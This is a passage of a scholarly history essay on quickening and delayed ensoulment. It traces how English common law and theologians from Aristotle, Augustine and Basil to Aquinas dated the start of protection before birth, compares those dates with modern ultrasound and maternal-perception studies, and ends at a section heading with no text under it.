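# Quickening and delayed ensoulment: how law and theology dated the start of protection before birth

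## Two lines in pregnancy: felt movement and the arrival of a soul

Quickening is the first fetal movement that a pregnant woman feels, usually at about 18 to 20 weeks. Ensoulment, which older texts also call animation, is the moment when, on a given religious or philosophical view, a human soul is first present in the body growing in the womb. For centuries European courts and churches used one or the other to decide how serious a wrong it was to destroy a fetus. English common law, which judges made and jurists wrote down, came to draw the line at quickening. Theologians who followed Aristotle (fourth century BC) and Thomas Aquinas (thirteenth century AD) drew it at the arrival of a rational soul, the principle of life that they believed makes a living body a human being. Legislatures and the Catholic Church largely gave up both lines in the nineteenth century.

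To apply the English line, a court had to find out whether a woman had felt the fetus move. Theologians could not observe a soul, so they inferred its presence from the body. They held that a "formed" fetus, one with a recognisably human shape, had a rational soul and that an unformed one did not yet have it. Before modern imaging, nobody saw that shape until the fetus had left the womb, and many writers gave a count of days instead. The view that the rational soul arrives only when the body is sufficiently formed is called delayed ensoulment. The rival view, that the soul is present from conception, is called immediate ensoulment.

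The history provides a long comparison between two ways to set the start of protection, by a sign that people can detect (felt movement) or by a property that they believe matters but cannot detect (the arrival of a soul).

### The events in modern weeks

Doctors today count the weeks of a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before conception. The traditional day counts start at conception, so adding fourteen days to them puts both on the same scale.

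| Event | Days after conception | Weeks of pregnancy, modern count |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | 0 | 2 weeks |
| First movement visible by ultrasound | about 35 | 7 weeks |
| Traditional date for a male fetus | 40 | 7 weeks 5 days |
| Traditional date for a female fetus, shorter count | 80 | 13 weeks 3 days |
| Traditional date for a female fetus, longer count | 90 | 14 weeks 6 days |
| Woman feels movement, later pregnancies (average) | about 116 | 18.6 weeks |
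| Woman feels movement, first pregnancy (average) | about 122 | 19.4 weeks |

Lüchinger, Hadders-Algra and colleagues (2008), in *Fetal onset of general movements*, scanned 18 fetuses every week through the first trimester. All were conceived by in vitro fertilisation, so the date of conception was known. At seven weeks the head or rump bent slowly sideways for about a second. By nine or ten weeks they were moving different parts of the body in varying directions and at varying speeds.

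The woman feels none of this for another two months or more. Tsakiridis, Zerva and colleagues (2022), in *Maternal perception of fetal movements*, asked 2,009 women at a hospital in northern Greece to note when they were certain they had felt movement. The average was 19 weeks, though three women reported it at 14 weeks and a few felt nothing until 24. First-time mothers felt movement almost a week later than women who had given birth before. Women also tended to feel it later if they were older, weighed more or had a placenta on the front wall of the uterus. Jaafar, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Time of quickening is associated with the placental site and BMI*, followed 122 first-time mothers in Denmark without telling them where the placenta lay. Their average was also 19 weeks, ranging from day 96 to day 175 of pregnancy, and a placenta at the front delayed the sensation by 6.4 days. RCOG,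 the British college of obstetricians and gynaecologists, gives 18 to 20 weeks for most women, while NHS Wales gives 20 to 24 weeks for a first pregnancy, which is later than the average in either study.

Some of the variation may come from how sensitive each woman is to sensations in her body. *Association Between Gestational Weeks, Initial Maternal Perception of Fetal Movement* reports that among 32 pregnant women, those who were better at counting their heartbeats had noticed fetal movement earlier. The sample is tiny, and the link was too weak to distinguish from chance among women who had given birth before. Still, these results all indicate that the date of quickening depends on the fetus, the position of the placenta, and the woman.

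The fortieth day falls within a week of the first movement that ultrasound can show, presumably by coincidence, since nobody could have seen movement so early. It is about eleven weeks before the average woman feels movement. The ninetieth day matches the earliest reports in the Greek study but is still four weeks before the average.

Some writers treat felt movement and the arrival of the soul as the same event. Butler (2024), in *Context Matters*, a history of medieval law on pregnancy, uses ensoulment, animation and quickening as names for the first fetal movement the mother felt. Butler cites a gloss associated with the medieval jurist Azo, in which a boy quickens at forty days and a girl at eighty, and remarks that both figures are wrong because women first feel movement at 18 to 20 weeks. But if the glossator was dating the completion of the body, he was not estimating when women feel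 movement, and the difference is not his mistake. Joe Biden also merged the two events in a 2008 television interview, when he was a candidate for vice-president, by placing Aquinas's line at "quickening, 40 days after conception".

The confusion goes back at least to Aristotle, who associated his fortieth and ninetieth days with the first movement in the womb. If Butler is right that widespread anaemia made regular periods rare, few women could have corrected Aristotle from experience, because without regular periods a woman has no good way to date conception.

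The difference between the two events matters when someone has to judge a case. At 12 weeks of pregnancy, counted from the last period, seventy days have passed since conception. A churchman who allowed forty days for a male and eighty for a female would hold that a son already had a rational soul but a daughter did not. An English court that asked about felt movement would almost certainly find neither quick.

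### What changed when a pregnancy crossed the line

People objected to abortion before either line was crossed, and crossing one usually made the offence more serious: a sin became a worse sin, or a lesser offence became homicide. Gratian's *Decretum*, the twelfth-century textbook of church law, says that a person who procures an abortion before the soul enters the body is not a murderer. But Butler points out that it also condemns married couples who take contraceptives, so its disapproval extended to acts before conception. Most penitentials, the handbooks from which priests set penances, classed abortion as homicide after forty days, and priests imposed a penance for earlier abortions too.

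The penalty also depended on things other than the stage of pregnancy. Butler cites an eleventh-century Spanish penitential that set four years of penance for a deliberate abortion and two for an involuntary one. An English penitential gave ten years to a woman who acted to hide her lust and three to a woman who feared death in childbirth. Roman law had treated abortion by a married woman chiefly as a wrong to her husband, because it deprived him of children. On that view the fetus was not the victim, so its stage of development mattered little.

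Not every text graded the offence by stage of pregnancy. The *Mirror of Justices*, an English legal treatise of the 1290s, denied that any killing in the womb was murder. The grades were also rarely applied in practice. Historians of medieval England, Italy and church law have found only a handful of trials for abortion by herbs. According to Butler, most of the cases that reached court were against men who had beaten a pregnant woman until she miscarried, and in England these typically ended in acquittal.

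### Three jobs for a sign

A rule can use a sign such as quickening to define the line where protection begins, to give evidence of a hidden property, or to settle what a court will accept as proof. Distinguishing these three uses is a modern aid to reading the sources. Jurists and theologians of the time did not teach the distinction as a doctrine, and the same writer may shift from one use to another within a sentence.

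If quickening defines the line, felt movement itself makes the wrong more serious, much as an eighteenth birthday makes a person an adult in law. People can dispute whether the woman felt movement, as they can dispute a birth certificate, but they cannot object that the law is wrong about some deeper fact, because the rule does not refer to one.

When movement is treated as evidence, what matters is the presence of the soul, or of life itself, and movement counts because it indicates that presence. *Facts and Observations on Quickening* (1812), published in a London medical journal under the name Medicus, attributes this view to the old philosophers and physicians. They believed that the fetus became animated and moved for the first time, and that the mother felt the result. Medicus complained that courts had adopted the theory and used it to set the degree of guilt for abortion.

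A rule of proof sets out what a court needs before it may convict of the graver offence, not what happens in the womb at quickening. Judges had a practical reason to want such a rule, because for most of this history nobody could be sure early on that a woman was pregnant. A missed period proved little, and quickening was often the first reliable sign, according to an article on History News Network. A judge could believe that the fetus had been alive for months and still refuse to sentence anyone to death unless the woman had felt it move.

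A sign used as evidence can fail in two ways. It can be absent when the property is present, which is a missed case, or seem to appear when the property is absent, which is a false alarm. Thomas Denman, a leading English writer on midwifery, knew of both problems. In an 1805 textbook that Medicus quotes, he wrote that some women did not notice the motion because it was so obscure, and that others found it so indistinct that they confused it with other sensations.

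Missed cases are common by any modern measure. If movement is the property in question, every fetus is a missed case for weeks. At the end of the nineteenth week of pregnancy (18 weeks and 6 days), 1,264 of the 2,009 women whom Tsakiridis and colleagues followed, or 63 per cent, had not yet reported any movement. It is harder to establish how common false alarms are. Neither the Greek nor the Danish study can show this, because both enrolled women whose pregnancies had already been confirmed by ultrasound and relied on each woman's word for when she first felt movement. *Medical Evidence on the Duration of Human Pregnancy*, a nineteenth-century review, gives a hint. It collected accounts of quickening from the tenth week to the twenty-sixth and concluded that quickening was little help in dating a pregnancy. Ten weeks is earlier than any woman reported in the modern studies, even if the old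 writers were counting from conception. Some of the women who reported quickening that early had probably misdated conception, and some had probably felt something other than the fetus.

A sign can also fail as evidence because it has no connection with the property. A reviewer in an Edinburgh medical journal argued in 1810 that growth in the womb is gradual and that quickening is "merely the motions of the child becoming sensible to the mother". On that account, quickening marks a change in what the woman can feel and gives no reason to think that the fetus has just acquired anything. Medicus went further and thought that the sensation came from the uterus rising suddenly out of the pelvis, and so belonged "not to the child but to the mother". Obstetricians no longer accept his theory, but the ultrasound findings have strengthened the reviewer's point.

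A fetus may move at 12 weeks, though its mother does not feel it until 19. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* (Fagard, Esseily and colleagues, 2018) describes fetuses that by 12 weeks startle, move the whole body or single limbs, and often touch their own faces. Would destroying such a fetus at 15 weeks be the graver wrong?

- If quickening defines the line, the answer is no. The woman has felt nothing, and an ultrasound recording of the fetus waving its arms would not bear on the matter.
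- If quickening is evidence of a soul, the answer is probably yes. Anyone who takes movement to show a soul should care about the movement, and the woman's sensation is just a slow instrument for detecting it. A better instrument pulls the line back to 12 weeks, and then to seven. A theologian who relied on the formed body would ignore movement and ask about shape, or count the days. Fifteen weeks is ninety-one days after conception, past every traditional date for either sex.
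- If quickening is a rule of proof, the answer is that nobody can prove it. The court treats the act as the lesser wrong and leaves open whether the fetus already had whatever makes killing it worse. Should the court later agree to admit ultrasound, the result could change without any change in what the law protects.

In 1750, a court that used quickening as a definition would have given the same judgment as one that used it as a rule of proof. They would have disagreed only if someone had a better instrument, and for most of the period nobody did. This is partly why the old texts seldom make clear which use is meant. William Blackstone, the English jurist whose commentaries of the 1760s became the standard statement of the common law, dated the legal start of life to when an infant "is able to stir" in the womb, but a fetus can stir about twelve weeks before anyone feels it.

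## Aristotle, Exodus and Augustine: the formed and the unformed fetus

Aristotle used the word "soul" for whatever enables a living thing to live as it does. A plant takes in food and grows, so it has a nutritive soul. An animal also perceives, which requires a sensitive soul, and a human also thinks, which requires a rational one. In the second book of *On the Generation of Animals*, he asked when an embryo acquires each kind of soul and where each comes from.

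### Three souls in order

Aristotle held that an embryo acquires the different kinds of soul in sequence. At first it seems to "live the life of a plant", since it absorbs nourishment and does little else. As it develops, it acquires the sensitive soul and becomes an animal. It becomes a particular kind of animal, such as a horse or a man, only later, because the species is the goal of the process and the goal develops last. The embryo has each soul potentially before it has it actually.

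Aristotle inferred the two lower souls, the nutritive and the sensitive, from what a living thing did or what parts it had. Wind-eggs, the infertile eggs that birds lay without mating, go bad, which an egg of wood or stone never does, so he concluded that they must have had some share in life. But they never turn into chicks, so he reasoned that they had only the nutritive soul, the lowest kind. He inferred the sensitive soul from the parts of the body, arguing that without it no face, hand or flesh could exist, or they would be no better than parts of a corpse.

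Aristotle allowed that the embryo might have a sensitive soul only potentially. The presence of a hand therefore shows that the embryo is the kind of thing that will feel, but not whether it already does. Scholars still disagree about when, on his account, the embryo is actually an animal, and some think it is one from the beginning.

This method fails for the faculty of reason. Aristotle argued by elimination. A power that works through the body cannot exist without a body, as walking cannot exist without feet, so the nutritive and sensitive powers cannot arrive from outside without one. They cannot arrive inside the semen either, because semen is only a secretion of food that the body is still changing. He believed that thinking is not the activity of any bodily part, so this argument does not prevent reason from coming from outside. He concluded that only reason enters from outside and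 only reason is divine. He called when and how this happens a question of the greatest difficulty, and he gave no day for it.

That conclusion suited later believers in a soul that can exist apart from the body. Connell (2021), in *Nous alone enters from outside*, argues that they misread it. She points out that, for Aristotle, people think with images left by perception, and the heart directs the growth of a body suited to thought. David Balme, an earlier commentator, thought Aristotle meant that semen carries a disembodied intellect along with the bodily powers. Connell answers that a bodily mixture could hardly carry something without a body.

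Her explanation of why the puzzle arose matters more for dating the soul. The capacities for nutrition and sensation develop along with visible parts of the body, so an observer can follow them, but thinking has no organ whose growth would show that the capacity for it has arrived. The rational soul is therefore the only one for which Aristotle gave no sign, yet theologians later made the question of homicide depend on it. When they inferred its presence from a human shape, they were using evidence that he had connected with sensation.

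### Forty, ninety and eighty days

Aristotle's famous day counts come from *The History of Animals*, which puts the first movement of a male fetus at about the fortieth day, usually on the right side of the womb, and that of a female at about the ninetieth, on the left. He warned against treating this as accurate, because there were many exceptions. He added that the embryo, until then a fleshlike mass, starts to separate into distinct parts around the same time.

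Aristotle also described miscarried embryos. He wrote that a male lost on the fortieth day holds together in a membrane if put into cold water but dissolves in any other fluid. The embryo inside the membrane is the size of a large ant, with all its limbs visible, a penis, and very large eyes. A female lost in the first three months usually has no distinct parts yet, but one that reaches the fourth month quickly develops them. He concluded that females develop more slowly than males in the womb but faster after birth.

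Some of this is good observation. An embryo of forty days is a little over a centimetre long and does have limbs and conspicuous eyes. But its sex does not show yet, because the bud that will become a penis or a clitoris looks the same in both sexes for several more weeks. Perhaps observers took every specimen with a visible bud for a male and called only the shapeless ones female. This is a guess, but it would explain why the female count is so much longer. Observers could not have learned about movement from a specimen in a dish of water, and Aristotle does not explain how he dated it. He also does not mention the soul anywhere in the chapter.

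The figure of eighty days for a female comes instead from chapter 12 of Leviticus, which sets the period of purification for a woman who has given birth. The period is seven days and then thirty-three for a son, and fourteen and then sixty-six for a daughter, which makes forty and eighty. Hesychius of Jerusalem, a fifth-century commentator, explained the two periods by how long male and female bodies took to form in the womb. Van der Lugt (2008), in *L'animation de l'embryon humain et le statut de l'enfant à naître*, a study of medieval thought on the embryo, traces the idea from him to the Ordinary Gloss, the standard medieval commentary on the Latin Bible, which made it popular. The eighty days therefore came from a rule about mothers after childbirth, not from examining embryos. The gloss associated with Azo, which Butler faulted for misdating quickening, gives the same two numbers and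 probably belongs to the same tradition.

Augustine, the north African bishop who lived from 354 to 430, held that the body takes forty-six days to form in the womb. Van der Lugt shows how he drew the number from the Gospel of John, where Jesus speaks of his body as a temple and his hearers reply that their temple took forty-six years to build. Augustine matched those years to days of growth. In his account, the matter is like milk for six days, turns to blood over nine, solidifies over twelve, and takes on the outline of all its limbs over eighteen. These stages add up to forty-five days, and he added one more to stand for their sum.

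In the *Pantegni*, an Arabic medical encyclopedia that Constantine the African translated into Latin in the eleventh century, a boy in a nine-month pregnancy takes forty days to form and a girl forty-five. Each first moves after twice that time, on day eighty for a boy and day ninety for a girl. Aristotle, by contrast, had placed formation and first movement at about the same time.

Van der Lugt observes that these calendars describe the formation of the body and leave out the soul. Anyone who used them to date the soul's arrival had to assume that it came when the body was complete. The counts could not be used to test this assumption, because none came from observing a soul.

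Aristotle attached no penalty to any of these days. He rules on abortion in the *Politics*, where he discusses how a city should limit its population. He writes that if custom forbids parents to abandon newborn children, couples who have too many should procure an abortion "before sense and life have begun", because what is lawful depends on life and sensation. By "life" he presumably meant animal life, since he held that an embryo lives like a plant from the start. Sensation is therefore the deciding property for him, whereas Aquinas, who adopted his sequence of souls, would make the rational soul decisive.

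He gives no test for sensation in that passage. A reader could construct one from the other two works, since Aristotle held that the parts of an animal require a sensitive soul and that they become distinct at about forty or ninety days. Visible shape would then serve as a proxy for the capacity to feel, which nobody could check.

### One law in Hebrew and in Greek

A visible test that the law could use came from the Greek translation of the Bible. Jewish translators in Alexandria translated the Torah into Greek in the third century BC, in what is known as the Septuagint. Exodus 21:22–25 covers the case of men who fight and strike a pregnant woman, so that her child comes out. The Hebrew and Greek texts differ over what decides the penalty.

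| Penalty for the man who struck her | Hebrew | Greek Septuagint |
|---|---|---|
| A fine, which the husband proposes and judges assess | No *ason* ("harm" or "mishap") follows | The child is not fully formed |
| Life for life | *Ason* follows | The child is fully formed |

The Hebrew does not specify who must suffer the harm. Kugel (2015), in *What Does the Torah Say About Abortion*, holds that all ancient interpreters thought the woman had miscarried and the child had died, but disagreed about what further mishap would raise the penalty. Van der Lugt interprets the harm as an injury to the mother, so a man who causes a miscarriage without otherwise hurting her owes only money. The translators' note on Biblia, a Bible website, favours a premature birth, partly because the Hebrew phrase for the children "coming out" suits a birth better than a miscarriage. If that is right, the harm could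 include the child's death. None of these readings makes the penalty depend on how far the pregnancy had gone.

In the Greek translation of Exodus, the penalty depends only on whether the fetus is formed. Kugel regards this change from the Hebrew as the translators' own interpretation of the words "no mishap". Sefaria's *Unit 3(C): Abortion Law and Ethics* reproduces an English version by Larry Perkins, in which the attacker pays a fine if the child "comes forth not fully formed", but the penalty is life for life if it is formed. The Greek word for "fully formed", *exeikonismenon*, comes from the word for an image or likeness.

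If a blow causes a stillbirth in the eighth month and the woman recovers, the attacker pays a fine under the Hebrew text, provided that "harm" there means harm to her. Under the Greek version, he forfeits his life. If she instead miscarries in the sixth week and dies, her death is plainly harm under the Hebrew law, and the penalty is life for life. The Greek clause deals only with the child, so a court would have to look elsewhere in the law for the penalty for killing her.

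The translators had turned a law about the result of a blow into one that made the penalty for killing a fetus depend on its stage of development. Their rule required no theory of the soul and was fairly easy to apply, because the child had already left the womb and people could examine it. But the rule did not specify how much shape was enough, and Aristotle's embryo, the size of an ant but already with limbs, would have been a hard case.

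### Augustine on the soul in an unformed body

Augustine read the law in an old Latin translation of the Greek, where the penalty for the loss of a formed child is *animam pro anima*. Since *anima* can mean either "life" or "soul", the wording may have encouraged readers to ask about the soul, and Augustine remarks that people usually did so at this passage. Joseph Komonchak, a Catholic theologian writing in Commonweal, gives Augustine's answer in Latin with a translation.

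Augustine reasoned from the penalty that, because the law does not treat the loss of an unformed child as homicide, it does not regard that child as a man. One explanation is that an unformed body has no soul, so destroying it cannot be killing, which on this view means removing a soul. Augustine would not commit himself to this, because he thought the question of the soul too great for a hasty opinion. He also considered the possibility that the unformed child already has a soul in some unformed way. Even then, he argued, the law would have a reason not to call its destruction homicide, because flesh without form has no senses yet, and nobody can speak of a living soul in a body that lacks sensation.

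Augustine thus left open whether an unformed fetus has a soul, but held that destroying it is not homicide, either because it has no soul or because its body cannot yet sense. In both cases a judge can see only the shape, which serves as evidence of a soul in the first argument and of senses in the second. The second argument comes close to Aristotle's rule in the *Politics*. Komonchak was replying to the American politician Nancy Pelosi, who had cited the passage to defend her decisions on abortion. He thought it helped her less than she supposed, because Augustine had allowed that an unformed body might have a soul. Yamauchi (2022) notes that Augustine also considered destroying an unformed fetus immoral, though not murder.

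Augustine raises the same doubt in *The Enchiridion*, his handbook of Christian belief, when he discusses the resurrection of the dead. He asks when an infant begins to live in the womb, and whether life is present but hidden before the infant moves. He doubts that anyone can find out. But he thinks it too bold to deny that a fetus ever lived when surgeons have had to cut it out limb by limb to save the mother. He reasons that if it lived, it could die, and if it died, it will rise again. He is less sure about unformed miscarriages. Most people, he writes, would suppose that they perish like seeds that never sprouted, but he does not rule out that God will supply at the resurrection whatever their bodies lacked.

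Augustine recognized that a fetus can be alive before it moves. He did not apply the same doubt to the law in Exodus, although if an unformed fetus already had a soul, the law would punish a homicide with only a fine. His argument from the senses answers this worry only if the fetus's shape reliably indicates whether it has sensation, and he offers no evidence that it does.

Other writers of his time relied on shape with less hesitation. Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, wrote in a letter that there is no homicide until the scattered elements in the womb have taken on their appearance and limbs. Donceel, in *Immediate Animation and Delayed Hominization*, quotes the letter as evidence that Latin Christian writers generally preferred the view that the soul arrives late. Van der Lugt cites a fourth-century text that medieval readers wrongly attributed to Augustine. Its author argued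 from the creation of Adam, whose body God shaped before breathing life into it.

The Stoics dated the soul's arrival later still, to birth. They regarded the fetus as part of its mother's body until then, and held that the newborn's first breath of cold air turned its vital breath into a soul. Birth was also something people could witness, and Roman jurists then argued about what proved that a child had been alive. One school required a cry, while another accepted any movement of the body.

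Jerome translated Exodus from the Hebrew, and his version, which became the Bible of the medieval West, lacks the clause about the formed child. The distinction between the formed and the unformed fetus still survived there because, as van der Lugt explains, medieval writers followed Augustine's comment on the older wording, as Gratian did in his *Decretum*.

### Basil's refusal

The Septuagint, the Bible of Greek Christians, distinguished the formed from the unformed fetus, but many of them did not use that threshold. Donceel reports that the Greek Fathers, the leading theologians of the early Greek church, generally believed that the soul was present from conception, with Theodoret as an exception. Gregory of Nyssa argued that because a human being consists of soul and body, both must begin together, or the person would be older or younger than his own soul. His argument rests on what a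 person is rather than on any physical sign, so nothing found by examining an embryo could count against it.

Gregory's brother, Basil of Caesarea, reached a similar practical result for different reasons. In a letter of 374 or 375 setting out rules of church discipline, he declared a woman who purposely destroys her unborn child guilty of murder. "With us", he added, "there is no nice enquiry as to its being formed or unformed." The phrase suggests that he knew of people who did enquire. He reasoned that the woman intends the death and also attacks herself, since most women who attempt it die. He nonetheless set her penance at ten years instead of a lifetime and wanted its length to depend on the quality of her repentance.

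Donceel lists Basil among those who placed the soul at conception and cites a letter to Amphilochius, the bishop to whom Basil addressed these rules. But Basil does not mention the soul in this rule. He may have believed it was present from conception, or he may have thought that nobody could know and that a confessor should not have to decide. The rule is compatible with both views because the offence depends on the woman's intention and not on the fetus's stage of growth.

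## Aquinas and medieval church law: a succession of souls

By the twelfth century, theologians in western Europe had Augustine's conclusion that destroying an unformed fetus is not homicide, but no agreed account of when the soul arrives. The mid-century philosopher William of Conches listed four candidates: conception, the completion of the body's shape, movement, and birth. He admitted that he had read nothing decisive, though he thought most people favoured the completed shape. Van der Lugt agrees that this was the majority view and finds few writers who chose movement, the sign that English courts came to use. One of those few, Constantine the African, wrote that the heart and liver form in the fourth month, when the soul enters and the fetus moves. Medieval texts do not make clear whether "movement" means the stirring of the fetus or what the mother feels.

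Theologians also had a doctrinal reason to deny that the soul arrives at conception. Augustine had taught that unbaptised infants cannot enter heaven, and no priest could baptise a child in the womb. Anselm of Canterbury, who died in 1109, pointed out that seed often perishes before it reaches human shape. If it had a rational soul from the first moment, God would have to damn a soul each time this happened, which Anselm thought absurd. Van der Lugt suggests that the Eastern Church accepted immediate ensoulment more readily partly because it did not share the Latin doctrine of original sin.

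Until about 1200, Latin scholars tended to think of the embryo as a body still being formed, which came to life when God put the soul in. They compared its earlier growth to that of plants, which they believed had no soul. Aristotle's biology, which reached them in Latin in the early thirteenth century, contradicted this by holding that whatever feeds and grows has a soul. On this view the embryo had a soul from the start, so theologians had to explain what happened to that soul when the rational soul arrived.

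### Aquinas's argument, step by step

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar, answered this question in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, a defence of Christian belief, and returned to it in his theology textbook, the *Summa Theologiae*. His argument, drawn from both works, is as follows.

1. A soul is the form of a living body. It makes the body the kind of thing it is and accounts for what it can do.
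2. A form can exist only in matter that suits it. For a soul, that means a body with organs.
3. The human soul thinks, and thinking draws on images that the senses and the imagination supply. Those powers need organs.
4. An early embryo has no such organs. But it takes in food and grows, so it must have a soul of a lower kind.
5. A body can have only one soul at a time, and a soul cannot turn by degrees into a soul of another kind.
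6. So when the body becomes fit for a higher soul, the old one perishes and the new one takes over everything it did. A nutritive soul gives way to a sensitive soul, which gives way to a rational one.
7. Nothing material can produce a rational soul, so God creates it when the body is ready.

Each step ruled out a view that somebody held. Roland of Cremona, an earlier Dominican, had held that the mother's soul kept the embryo alive until its own soul arrived. Aquinas replied that feeding means turning food into one's own body, which requires a power inside the thing that feeds, and that nobody sees or hears through a power in someone else.

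Others held that semen contains a complete soul, which is inactive because it lacks organs. Aquinas thought this misunderstood the soul, which organises and animates a body with organs and so cannot be present before them. He added that, on their view, the animal would be complete as soon as the semen left the father, and every emission without conception would waste a rational soul.

Aquinas's teacher, Albert the Great, described a single form that becomes more perfect as the embryo develops, until God adds the intellect. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, objected that a substantial form, the form that makes a thing what it is, does not come in degrees. Adding a perfection to it produces a different species, just as adding one to a number produces a different number. He also argued on religious grounds that if God merely raised the sensitive soul to reason, the rational soul would die with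 the body, because a sensitive soul arises and dies with the body.

The remaining option was for each new soul to join the earlier ones. Robert Kilwardby, another Dominican, and John Peckham, a Franciscan, both later archbishops of Canterbury, held that the nutritive, sensitive and rational principles stay distinct but together make up one soul. Supporters compared this to joining two triangles to form a square, then adding a third to form a pentagon. Aquinas answered that a thing owes its unity to its form, so a man with three souls would not be one thing.

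The seventh step seems to conflict with the third. Aquinas thought that semen, a bodily thing, could not produce the intellect because the body takes no part in the act of understanding, yet he made the rational soul wait for bodily organs. He explained that the intellect has no organ of its own but depends on powers that do, since it works on images from the senses, so a rational soul in a body without organs would have nothing to think about.

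Aquinas also believed that a formative power in the froth of the semen shapes the body, acting on behalf of the father's soul. The embryo's own soul does not construct the main organs, so the rational soul can come after they are in place.

Like Aristotle, Aquinas had evidence in the embryo for the two lower souls but none for the rational one. The rational soul also takes over feeding and sensing from the soul it replaces, so an observer who could see into the womb would notice no difference on the day it arrived. A human shape indicates at most that the body is ready for a rational soul. It is a further assumption that God supplies the soul at that point.

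A few scholars explained the same observations without a succession of souls. An anonymous university teacher in the 1270s and the Italian physician Dino del Garbo, early in the next century, held that the whole soul is present in the embryo from conception. In their view, its powers appear one after another because some need more organs than others. They too would expect an embryo to live like a plant, then like an animal, then like a human. Examining embryos therefore could not have settled their dispute with Aquinas, which was about what a soul is.

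### How much of a body is enough

Aquinas seldom gave a date for ensoulment. Haldane and Lee (2003), in *Aquinas on Human Ensoulment, Abortion and the Value of Life*, find one place in an early commentary where he follows Aristotle in dating it to forty days for a male and ninety for a female. They use this passage to settle a dispute about which organs he thought had to be present before ensoulment.

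Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, reads Aquinas as requiring a brain and senses developed enough to support thought. Haldane and Lee reply that Aquinas can hardly have believed a forty-day-old embryo could think, and that on Pasnau's reading even a six-week-old baby would not yet be human, since its brain cannot support conceptual thought either. They argue that Aquinas must have meant that the beginnings of the organs have to be present. In *Souls and the Beginning of Life*, Pasnau (2003) uses Aquinas's metaphysics to defend counting abortion as murder only after about the middle of the second trimester. Haldane and Lee combine the same metaphysics with modern embryology to defend conception as the starting point.

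The forty days are good evidence for Haldane and Lee's reading of what Aquinas himself believed. But the two readings would date ensoulment months apart, and Aquinas's principle that the body must suit the soul is consistent with both. He seems simply to have taken the date from Aristotle, who had not been asking about the rational soul.

### The exception for Christ

Aquinas made Christ the one exception to delayed ensoulment. He believed that the Son of God became man at the instant of his conception in Mary and took on a body that already had a rational soul, which an ordinary embryo could not receive at that instant. In the fourth book of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he therefore concluded that Christ's body had its complete human form from the first moment and afterwards only grew.

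Other solutions drew on Augustine, who had compared Christ's body to the temple that took forty-six years to build. He had described the body as developing gradually, like anyone else's. Some theologians therefore proposed that it received its soul at conception and its complete shape on the forty-sixth day, and others that it received both on the forty-sixth day. According to Van der Lugt, neither proposal lasted, because the first meant that God became man in a body that was not yet organised, and the second meant that he was only partly a man for six weeks.

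Aquinas held so firmly that a rational soul needs a body with organs that he supposed Christ's body was formed by a miracle rather than accept a soul without them. Latin theologians did not extend this exception to anyone else. Maximus the Confessor, a seventh-century Greek theologian, had instead taken Christ as the model of human nature and reasoned that, since Christ had a soul from conception, every human being did too.

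### Does one embryo survive the changes?

Suppose a woman conceives on 1 March and later gives birth to a son. On Aquinas's account, with Aristotle's figure of forty days, the son began to exist around 10 April. Before then, on this account, the womb held a plant-like being that perished and then an animal that also perished, and neither was the boy at an earlier stage. Yet people usually say, as Aquinas himself did, that an embryo becomes a human being, which implies that something lasts through the change.

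The difficulty comes from the fifth step. Aquinas allowed only one substantial form at a time, so the nutritive soul of 1 March is no longer there in November, as it would be if the souls accumulated. Vanden Bout (2013), in *Thomas Aquinas and the Generation of the Embryo*, thinks it "exceedingly difficult" on these terms to speak of one embryo that endures.

In 1277, as archbishop of Canterbury, Kilwardby condemned a list of theses at Oxford that included some from this embryology. He further argued that if each new form destroys the one before, the matter must return at every stage to a bare condition with no character of its own, which never happens in nature. The rational soul would then join bare matter, and the earlier preparation of the body would have been for nothing. This is awkward for Aquinas, who delayed the rational soul until the body was prepared for it.

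Aquinas had a partial answer. He accepted that generation has breaks, as growth and changes of quality do, and wrote that only movement from place to place is truly continuous. In his view, generation is still one process because a single formative power works in it from beginning to end and every stage serves a single goal. The intermediate beings are incomplete, belong to no finished species, and come into existence only so that something else can follow. Van der Lugt reports that Aquinas compared the formative power to the idea in a craftsman's mind, which guides the hand and the tool.

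That gives the process a unity, but a series of different things can share a maker and a purpose without being one thing. A carpenter who builds a chair from a model and then burns the model has not turned the model into the chair. Aquinas also weakened his answer later, in the *Summa Theologiae*, where the formative power disappears with the semen once the embryo has its sensitive soul. The power can then no longer link that embryo to the child.

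Most modern scholars have found the answer unsatisfactory. Silva (2015), in *Potentially Human?*, points out that Aquinas relied on Aristotle's idea of development towards a goal but rejected the gradual development that went with it. Bradley (2014), reviewing a book by Fabrizio Amerini in the Catholic magazine America, reports Amerini's verdict that the sameness of the embryo is a "simple stipulation". Bradley sees a stranger consequence of the theory, that the beginning of a human being is not a natural event, because the fetus has no natural power to become rational and God has to add the soul from outside.

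Vanden Bout tries to defend Aquinas by distinguishing being human from having a rational soul, which most readers equate. She argues from a survey of his texts that he regarded the embryo as human before it received a rational soul, though she grants that he did not work out the implications. Giles of Rome, a theologian of the generation after Aquinas, had moved some way towards this view. He held that a human embryo is never an animal in the way that a dog is, because the goal of its development already places it in its own species.

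If this repair is applied to abortion, the rational soul's arrival no longer marks the point at which killing the embryo kills a human being, because the embryo is already human before then. Aquinas and the church lawyers relied on the soul's arrival to mark that point. Without the repair, early abortion destroys a being that was going to perish in any case, and no human being yet exists for it to harm. Aquinas's theory implies this, though he did not use it to argue that early abortion was less grave.

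Church lawyers could ignore the dispute among Albert, Kilwardby and Aquinas over what happened to the earlier souls, because all three held that God adds the rational soul after conception, to a body already prepared for it.

### Homicide and the lesser sin

Haldane and Lee find only three passages that mention abortion in the more than eight million words Aquinas wrote, and each does so in passing. The most important comes in a question about accidental killing. An objector cites the law in Exodus about a man who strikes a pregnant woman, and infers that a person can be guilty of homicide without meaning to kill. Aquinas replies that striking her is itself unlawful, so the man is guilty of homicide if either the woman or the "animated foetus" dies, especially since such a blow so readily kills.

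The objector had quoted the law in Jerome's Latin version, which lacks the clause about the formed child. Aquinas himself added the reference to an ensouled fetus, without explaining why. He evidently expected his readers to know the distinction.

Aquinas also condemned abortion before ensoulment. According to Haldane and Lee, he considered it the same type of sin as contraception, which he regarded as grave. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he ranks sins that prevent the generation of a human being just below homicide, which destroys one that already exists. Whether the fetus had a soul therefore determined which of these two serious sins an abortion was.

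Aquinas also did not place an ensouled fetus above its mother. He asked whether someone might cut open a living woman to baptise a child who would otherwise die in the womb. He said no, because this would kill the mother, and one may not do evil to bring about good, even a child's salvation.

### Gratian, the Carthusian monk and Raymond of Peñafort

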